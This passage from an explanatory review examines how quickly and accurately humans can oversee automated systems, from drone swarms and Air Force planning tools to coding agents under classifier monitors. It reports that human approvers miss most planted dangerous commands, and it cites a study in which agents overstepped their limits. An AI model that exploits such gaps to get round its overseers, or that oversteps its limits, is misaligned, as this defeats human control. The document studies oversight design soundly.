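Explanations should therefore save time when people would otherwise have looked up the reasons themselves, and add time when people would otherwise have accepted or rejected the plan at a glance. The same explanation could speed up responses in one experiment and slow them down in another, depending on how carefully the participants checked plans without it.

When there is a deadline, an explanation can reduce accuracy, because reading it leaves less time for everything else. With a deadline of 0.6 units, the same explanation lowers accuracy from 65 to 62 per cent. It helps only when the deadline is longer than about 0.67 units.

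Supervising several agents makes the reading problem worse. *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021) describes experts who watched a mission with several drones and read explanations of their decisions. When several events happened close together, one expert had time to read the details for only one drone. Others complained that there was too much on the screen to evaluate before making a decision. An explanation that helps with one drone may be useless when explanations from four drones appear at once.

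More information can even make people faster but less accurate, as it did for the operators in Wright and colleagues' second experiment who also saw how old the information was.

Operators can get information about an agent's intentions by feeling or watching a control move, as well as by reading. In *Embodied Supervision*, Gilbert, Krishnan and Gillespie (2024) had ten people watch a cursor and say which of three moving targets it was following. An experimenter played the part of the automation and steered the cursor with a joystick. In one condition, the participants rested a hand on a second joystick that moved with the first. In another, they could see the second joystick move but didn't touch it.

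| Information about the steering | Accuracy | Delay in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.6% | 0.61 |
| Seeing the joystick | 84.7% | 0.56 |
| Feeling the joystick | 88.3% | 0.49 |

Participants answered faster and more accurately when they could feel the joystick, and faster but less accurately when they could see it. Some said seeing the joystick distracted them. With only ten participants, the one significant difference was in accuracy between feeling and seeing. The experimenter also steered less accurately whenever the joysticks were linked, which probably lowered accuracy in both of those conditions. The result suggests that operators can absorb extra information more easily when it doesn't compete for their visual attention, although someone supervising four drones couldn't hold a joystick for each one.

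### How much should the software do by itself?

Software can suggest an answer, prepare it for approval or act unless the operator objects. *Teammates Instead of Tools* (Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues, 2022) compared these arrangements in a task where one person supervised four drones searching for soldiers. The drones photographed the soldiers, and the operator or the software had to label each one as friendly, enemy or neutral. At the end, the operator chose a route without enemies for a convoy.

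In the manual version, the operator supplied every label. In the advice version, the software suggested a label and the operator selected one from a menu. In the consent version, the software selected a label and the operator confirmed or changed it. In the veto version, the software selected and confirmed the label, but the operator could go back and change it.

Each of the 41 people in the analysis used every version for five minutes, in varying order. The software found 24 soldiers, correctly labelled 22 of them, and missed another two.

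| | Manual | Advice | Consent | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets correctly identified | 84.3% | 85.0% | 89.1% | 88.5% |
| Workload score | 61.2 | 60.8 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
| People who chose a wrong route | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

People identified significantly more targets with the consent and veto versions than with the others, and reported lower workload and stress. Rebensky and colleagues did not report decision times, but every mission lasted five minutes, so people got more right in the same total time.

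Advice barely improved accuracy, even though it gave the same information as the consent version's label. One participant complained of still having to categorise every target. Selecting the label in advance removed that step, and probably also made people more likely to accept it. Accepting more labels without checking them raises accuracy when the software is right 92 per cent of the time, but it also lets more of its mistakes through. More participants failed to correct the software's wrong labels as it did more, and the share left uncorrected was highest with veto. People also found fewer of the missed soldiers with veto than with any other version.

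Operators may have added little to the overall scores. If the scores count all 26 soldiers, the software alone would have scored 84.6 per cent in the veto version, with four errors. The actual score was 88.5 per cent, so operators corrected about one of those errors in a typical mission. Because the software did so well alone, an operator could neglect the task and still score almost as high as someone who labelled everything by hand.

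Whether veto improves the trade-off between speed and accuracy depends on how people use the time they save. Suppose software is right 92 per cent of the time, and a ten-second review catches 70 per cent of its mistakes without introducing new ones. Reviewing every case gives 97.6 per cent accuracy at an average of ten seconds a case. Reviewing 40 per cent of cases at random gives 94.2 per cent at four seconds. If the operator only checks less often, veto makes decisions faster but less accurate. It improves both speed and accuracy if the operator can pick out the cases most likely to be wrong, or uses the saved time on a vehicle that needs help more.

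Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, give a fuller account of Cummings and Mitchell's 12-person experiment. It compared four versions of a system: a manual one, one with a timeline of upcoming tasks, one that also gave predictions and suggestions about busy periods, and the most automated one, which could fire weapons unless the operator vetoed it. A missile strike, unlike a mistaken label, can't be corrected later. Each participant completed one calm mission and one with nearly twice as many changes of plan.

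With veto, drones spent less time waiting for help, and people got the best scores. When plans changed often, people with veto scored significantly higher than people with the predictions and suggestions, who got the worst results. But people with veto also destroyed more targets they had been told to spare than people with either intermediate version did. Mitchell and colleagues think these people became complacent and let the software fire without enough supervision.

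This is uncertain because people made only eight such mistakes in the whole experiment, seven of them when plans changed often, and the differences between versions were not significant. People using the manual version also made more of these mistakes than those using the intermediate versions, so automation can't be the only cause.

The ranking also depends on the scoring. Operators lost 45 points for destroying a forbidden target, the same number they gained for an average target. If the forbidden target were a friendly aircraft, few people would accept one such mistake in exchange for one more successful strike. Mitchell and colleagues considered the timeline the most dependable choice. People using it had moderate scores and some of the lowest workloads, and they tied for the fewest forbidden strikes. The timeline made upcoming work easier to see and left the decision to fire to the operator.

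Rebensky and colleagues left out full autonomy because they expected people to keep supervising such drones. Roundtree and colleagues describe earlier research in which swarms searching for resources did best with no operator in simple surroundings, but did best in complex surroundings when an operator could select and direct part of the swarm. In another experiment, where robots chose the best of several sites, little intervention worked best when the information was reliable, and more worked best when the information was inaccurate or incomplete. Removing the operator can therefore improve both speed and accuracy, but only on problems the robots already handle well.

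Operators can also keep control of the goals while software works out the details. Clare, Cummings and colleagues (2012), in *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, let people change an automated planner's goals during a mission with several vehicles. They could choose either a single goal or any combination of goals. With combinations, they had better situation awareness and more spare mental capacity, and rated their own performance higher, but their performance did not differ significantly. The spare capacity could still help in a busier mission, but the ratings alone are a poor reason to expect better decisions.

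### Alerts that help people notice a problem

In Mitchell and colleagues' experiment, failure to notice problems accounted for 63 per cent of waiting time when plans changed rarely and 72 per cent when they changed often. It also correlated strongly with lower mission scores (−0.89). Part of that correlation comes from the experiment's design, because a missed target both lost points and added 30 seconds of waiting. Even so, an alert could save a lot of time without shortening the decision itself.

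Bahodi, van Berkel and colleagues (2024), in *Show Me What's Wrong*, tested this with simulated robots that followed set paths on a map. Every five seconds, one robot began to drift off its path. Six seconds later, it either corrected itself or stopped, unless the operator had already sent it back. The drift was always visible on the map. In half the trials, a warning icon also appeared next to the robot's name in a list.

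The analysis covered 21 people, who each supervised teams of three and six robots, with and without warnings, in a balanced order. With six robots, the warnings made people about 2.1 seconds faster at redirecting a robot that had left its path, and the median number of robots that came to a complete stop fell from two to zero. With three robots, people reacted about one second faster, but the number that stopped did not change significantly.

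With the warnings, people noticed the problem earlier, so they gained time and prevented failures without having to decide on less evidence. Because the same people worked with and without the warnings, this is some of the clearest evidence that a design change can improve both speed and accuracy. But the correct response was always obvious, so the experiment provides little information about alerts for problems that require judgment.

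The warnings were also always accurate. Bahodi and colleagues cite research showing that false alarms reduce trust, and a driving experiment in which people had less confidence in skid warnings that often came early. They also cite research on vehicle supervision in which warnings lost their value when they came too late. Designers therefore face another speed–accuracy trade-off when deciding how much evidence the software needs before it raises an alarm. Waiting for more evidence reduces false alarms but gives operators less time to respond.

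### Which changes improve both measures?

The evidence for improving both speed and accuracy is strongest for accurate alerts, at least when the operator can see at once what to do. The abstract display probably also made people choosing sites faster and more accurate, but confirming this would require randomly assigning people to displays. Software that prepares an answer for the operator to approve should help when it is reliable and the operator still checks the cases that matter. The evidence for long-term predictions is weaker, since people became somewhat more accurate on hard decisions but somewhat less accurate on easy ones.

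Explanations and vetoes can improve both speed and accuracy, but they don't always. An explanation improves both only if it saves more time than it takes to read. A veto saves time because people check less, so its effect on accuracy depends on how good the software is and whether people check the right cases.

The best test would have the same people use the old and new versions of a system under several deadlines. If people are more accurate with the new version at every deadline, it improves the trade-off between speed and accuracy. If it helps only when people have plenty of time, as an explanation might, the test will show how much time they need. Comparing a single average time and success rate for each version can't show whether the new version improves the trade-off when one is faster and the other more accurate.

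An organisation may also lose the improvement by giving each operator more to supervise. In Bahodi and colleagues' experiment, people with warnings reacted about as quickly with six robots as with three. With six robots and warnings, they reacted about 0.9 seconds faster than people with three robots and no warnings, but the difference was not significant. An employer who introduced warnings and doubled the number of robots per operator might therefore see little or no improvement in how quickly each robot gets help.

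## What does this imply for human oversight when time is short?

When time is short, an operator can often catch more mistakes by reviewing a few well-chosen cases properly than by hurrying through all of them. This matters outside the laboratory because, as of late 2026, AI tools write battle plans and software much faster than people can check them. The main legal rules on human oversight don't set a minimum length for a review or a minimum number of mistakes it must catch, so whoever designs and runs the system has to decide both.

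### Military planning

The US Air Force has tested AI planning tools in a series of short trials called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In May 2026, it combined tools from the first three DASH trials in a larger trial.

| Trial | People without the tools | AI tools, or people using them | Quality of the AI's plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 2 (2025) | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | About as accurate as people's |
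| DASH 3 (2025) | About 19 minutes, 48% viable | Under 1 minute | 97% viable with the best tool |
| Combined trial (2026) | 1 task in 50 to 60 minutes | 5 or 6 tasks in the same time | No figures |

The speeds for DASH 2 come from a general quoted in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). He added that some of the AI's plans would not have worked. Their faults, such as overlooking which sensor suited the weather, were subtle enough that a hurried reviewer could easily miss them. Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, from the service's own press office, reports that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. At 30 seconds per solution, an officer would need more than 50 hours to check one tool's output.

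*Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley) reports more impressive results from DASH 3, where the best tool was both faster and more often right than trained staff. Breaking Defense (2026) also reports that at least one tool made fewer errors than people. But the comparison is between the best of seven teams' tools and typical human performance, and the simulation couldn't fully include weather, so staff added its effects by hand. ExecutiveGov reports that in one of the DASH trials, crews worked first without the tools and then with them on a similar scenario, so practice may explain part of any improvement in the crews' performance.

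Faster planning could make oversight easier. If a plan takes one minute instead of 19, a crew can spend 18 minutes checking it and still keep to its old pace. But in the combined trial, at least one team seems to have used the time to do more tasks. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) quotes a captain whose team had needed up to an hour for a single task and, a week later, could finish five or six in that time with the tool. That is about ten minutes per task, including any checking.

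The Air Force trials are also moving towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer, according to the colonel in charge, whom Henley quotes in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*. A plan for such a problem could be viable and still be a poor choice, so a high viability score would be weaker evidence that an officer could safely approve the plan at a glance.

### One operator with many vehicles

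In OFFSET, a US defence research programme that held its last field exercise in 2021, one person commanded a swarm of more than 100 real drones and ground robots. Researchers including Adams, who also worked on the experiments with robot collectives, used body sensors to estimate the commander's workload. The estimates often exceeded their threshold for overload, but only for a few minutes at a time.

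The commander could manage this many vehicles by giving groups of them a tactic, such as surrounding a building, instead of steering each one. Neerincx and colleagues recommend similar prepared "plays", a term from sports, for any team that has to act quickly. A play leaves people fewer decisions to make, so they can spend more time on each. But a workload estimate doesn't measure how good the decisions were, and a mistaken command to a large group can affect every vehicle in it.

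### One person with many software agents

In September 2026, the AI company Anthropic published a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which dozens of AI agents had written in 11 days under one researcher's direction. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a second run in which 1,000 agents proved the theorem again in 28.7 hours with no researcher steering them. They started with some of the results from the first run. Giving each agent one minute of attention an hour would have required about 17 people working without a break.

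Software supervised the agents instead. Before each command or file edit ran, a classifier labeled it as allowed or forbidden. Another program reviewed the agents' actions separately, and each agent worked in a sealed environment without internet access. A computer can check every step of the proof, so nobody had to read it to know that it was correct. Few other tasks have results that can be checked this reliably.

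In everyday programming, people still make many of the decisions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, typically worked for about 45 seconds before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. Someone supervising ten agents that each stopped every 45 seconds would have an average of 4.5 seconds to deal with each stop.

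Experienced users approved all actions automatically in more than 40 per cent of sessions, compared with about 20 per cent for new users. They also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns, against 5 per cent for new users. They seem to have stopped checking each step and started watching for signs of trouble, although the figures don't show whether they stepped in at the right moments.

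People who approve each action may not be checking much either. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 per cent of permission requests. This could be reasonable, since most requests are harmless, so the company also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Once per session, the screen showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The table shows how many of these commands the testers and an automatic check blocked. The last row follows from the published overlap between the two.

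| Who checked | Dangerous commands blocked | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 143 | 13.6% |
| Automatic check | 937 | 89.0% |
| Either one | 943 | 89.6% |

Adding the testers' decisions to the automatic check would have stopped only six more commands. Testers also got worse during a session, blocking about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early on and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

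Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had less reason to be careful because they weren't working on their own projects. Catch rates also leave out false alarms, so a check that blocked every command would have a perfect catch rate. Even so, the gap is so large that a person who approves one routine command after another looks like a very weak safeguard. In August 2026, Anthropic began making the automatic check the default for many users, while still recommending that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

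Independent research suggests the same. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. In most cases where an agent overstepped its limits, a person had explicitly approved the action. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure for the other developers was 67 per cent, which was not significantly different.

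### What the rules require

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) points out that current institutions assume oversight at human speed is enough. The main rules on human oversight require that people be able to understand and stop a system, but none sets a minimum time or accuracy for human review.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret and override their output, and stop them safely. These people must also be able to stay aware that they may rely on the system too much. The most concrete requirement is that, with some exceptions, two competent people must separately confirm a match from software that identifies people by biometric data, such as faces, before anyone acts on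 it. Another article requires the system to be suitably accurate, but it doesn't set an accuracy requirement for the reviewer.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to December 2027 for systems in listed uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Act exempts purely military systems, and its list of high-risk uses doesn't include ordinary coding agents. Article 14 therefore won't automatically apply to the Air Force's planners or most of the developers described here.

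The US Department of Defense sets its policy on autonomous weapons in Directive 3000.09. The 2023 version requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each attack. A weapon must finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request further instructions. The directive also exempts some supervised defensive weapons from a special senior review, including those that protect crewed bases and vehicles against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle one by one. The directive governs weapons, so its main requirements probably don't cover software that only proposes plans to an officer.

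Governments have also discussed autonomous weapons since 2017 in an expert group under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The group's 2025 drafts call for human judgement and control suited to the context, and for limits on a weapon's targets, duration, area and scale. People can set such limits before an attack begins, which could help when time is short. But like the other rules, the drafts don't specify a number of seconds or a required success rate.

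A fixed minimum review time would probably be a poor rule. Thirty seconds is too long for an obvious case and too short for many hard ones, and a bored reviewer can let the timer run out without looking at the case. A regulator could instead require an organisation to show what share of planted mistakes its reviewers catch in the time they normally have.

### Send people the cases where time helps

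An operator's time is most useful on uncertain cases that more evidence could settle and that the operator is likely to judge better than the system alone. Suppose software makes 1,000 decisions, 50 of them wrong. An operator has time to review 100 and corrects 70 per cent of the mistakes among them. A random 100 would contain about five mistakes, and the operator would correct three or four. If the software could select 100 cases that included 40 of the mistakes, the operator would correct 28.

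With coding agents, it may be better to send plans for human review than individual commands. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents for approval, but only 3 per cent of its permission requests. The higher rejection rate suggests that people stop to think about plans, although some may reject a good plan because they have changed their mind. A good decision about a plan can also prevent many bad commands later.

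Many users seem to want to check an agent's work at intermediate points. *Hedwig* (2026), which describes a system that adjusts how often a coding agent asks for input, surveyed 21 experienced users, and 11 preferred to check in at key milestones. Salerno and colleagues describe a study by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 people preferred confirming work at intermediate points to confirming it all at the end. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that some developers begin overseeing an agent even earlier, when they configure it and plan its work.

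The main objection is that software can misjudge which cases are hard. In the example, ten of the 50 mistakes never reach the operator because the software treated them as safe. Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This suggests that it can recognise difficulty to some extent, but Anthropic warns that it may not ask at the right moments.

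An organisation can look for these hidden mistakes by also sending operators a random sample of the cases that seemed safe. If 900 such cases contained ten mistakes, operators would have to check about 230 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. Letting each operator decide what to check may not work much better. Wu and colleagues found that the independence developers gave their agents depended far more on who the developer was (28 per cent of the variation) than on the type of work (2 per cent).

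### Choose the default action by the cost of each error

To choose a default action, let H be the harm if the system goes ahead when it should have held back, and D the harm if it holds back when it should have gone ahead. If p is the chance that going ahead is a mistake, going ahead does less harm on average when

$$p < \frac{D}{D+H}$$

Suppose wrongly deleting a company's database would do 1,000 times as much harm as a needless delay. The system should go ahead without an answer only if the chance of a mistake is below about 0.1 per cent. Wrongly overwriting a temporary file might do no more harm than a delay, so the system could go ahead whenever the chance of a mistake was below 50 per cent.

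Holding irreversible actions until a person approves them would interrupt relatively little work. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 per cent of the actions agents took through its public interface were irreversible. But if 1,000 agents each took one action a minute, eight irreversible actions would need approval every minute at that rate, and a single operator would have 7.5 seconds for each.

The system may not know how much harm an action could do. Sending code to a company's private repository is routine, but sending it to a public one could reveal the company's secrets. Anthropic's automatic check therefore looks at where the code is going before it allows the transfer.

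Sometimes both errors are serious. An air-defence system that holds fire may let a missile through, and one that fires may destroy a friendly aircraft. An opponent who knows the default could also exploit it, for example by triggering so many alarms that operators can't answer them all.

When time is short, people may have to make the important decisions before the emergency. Neerincx and colleagues argue that meaningful control depends on who decides, when they decide and how long they have, so teams should plan in advance when someone can step in. While they still have time to think, commanders could set where, when and against what a weapon may fire. But in Yan's experiment, the rules that people wrote in advance for their agents blocked less overreach than either approving each action or leaving the review to software.

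### Slow the agents when the queue grows

Suppose 20 software agents each send an operator a question every half hour and carry on with other work while they wait. That makes 40 questions an hour, but the operator needs two minutes for each and can answer only 30. After three hours, 30 questions are waiting and a new one waits an hour. The operator could keep up by answering each question in 90 seconds, but would take less care over each one and have no time for anything else.

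Pausing eight of the agents would cut questions to 24 an hour. The operator could then spend two minutes on each and have 12 minutes an hour left for the backlog. A simpler version is to stop giving agents new tasks until the queue is short again.

Planning tools can reduce an officer's workload without delaying anyone, by showing three good options instead of 300. The officer then depends on the software's ranking, so someone should occasionally check the options the software left out.

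Pausing can itself do harm. A drone that hovers uses up its battery, a car that stops in traffic may cause a crash, and a software agent that stops halfway through changing a database may leave it unusable. Designers therefore have to give each system points at which it can stop safely, and the operator needs to know how long it can stay stopped. A drone with 25 minutes of battery, for example, has to fly home if the pause will be long.

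Military organisations may refuse to slow down at all, because they use AI to decide faster than an adversary. When waiting would be more dangerous than a hasty mistake, they can add operators or let the system take over routine work. Neerincx and colleagues describe a study by De Greef and colleagues in which sharing work flexibly between people and the system made a real command-and-control team considerably more efficient, though this doesn't show that the team's decisions were just as accurate.

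### Test oversight by difficulty and time limit

An organisation can find out how much time its operators need by testing them under several time limits on easy and hard cases that contain known mistakes. Suppose operators catch 90 per cent of the mistakes in easy cases whether they have 10 seconds or 60, but in hard cases they catch 40 per cent with 10 seconds and 75 per cent with 60. The extra 50 seconds should then go to the hard cases. If operators catch few mistakes even with plenty of time, the organisation needs to give them better information or use a different safeguard.

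The Air Force's headline figures measure the speed and quality of plans, but not how often officers noticed that a plan was bad, so we can't use them to answer this question. A better trial would plant subtle faults in some plans and record how many of those faults officers caught in one, five and ten minutes, and how many good plans they rejected.

Such tests can easily overestimate how many mistakes operators catch, because people who expect mistakes look harder for them. In ordinary work, mistakes may be so rare that operators stop looking. A realistic test has to keep mistakes rare too, which makes it large. Measuring the catch rate to within about ten percentage points for each combination of three difficulty levels and three time limits would take around 870 planted mistakes. If only one case in 100 contained a mistake, operators would have to review about 87,000 cases.

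Anthropic's experiment kept mistakes rare by testing many people and planting a single mistake in each session. The dangerous command appeared only on the screen, so approving it did no damage. An organisation could also plant mistakes during normal work, as long as they can't trigger a real action or distract operators from a real emergency. Testing should continue after the system is in use. Neerincx and colleagues recommend watching for signs that a team's speed–accuracy trade-off is getting worse, which a single test before launch would miss.

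### From students and simulators to trained staff

The limits on attention carry over from the laboratory to real work more reliably than the exact figures do. Anyone who can answer 30 questions an hour will fall behind when 40 arrive, however well trained they are. But the four or five minutes that decisions took in the robot-collective experiments depended on how far and how fast the simulated drones flew. Scores fell 15 points when people hurried through puzzles about sick aliens, but we can't use that figure to predict how many more mistakes a nurse or an air-traffic controller would make.

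Training can make people faster and more accurate without making them reliable in every task. The crews in the Air Force trials had far more relevant experience than most participants in laboratory studies, yet in DASH 3 fewer than half of the options people produced without AI were viable. Checking a plan is a different task from writing one, so the same people might do much better or worse as reviewers.

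High stakes don't guarantee careful checking either. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65 developers worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. They reported approving six of the seven types of action without close review more often than other developers did. These are self-reports, and the difference may have other causes, such as heavier use of agents. Still, an employer shouldn't assume people will slow down because the work is dangerous.

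Much less is known about what happens over months or years. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 133 studies of people working with autonomous agents and found that few examined how such teams improve in the long term. Operators might learn with practice which cases to spend time on, or they might stop checking after thousands of uneventful approvals. The sessions described in earlier sections lasted two hours at most, which is too short to show which effect would be stronger.
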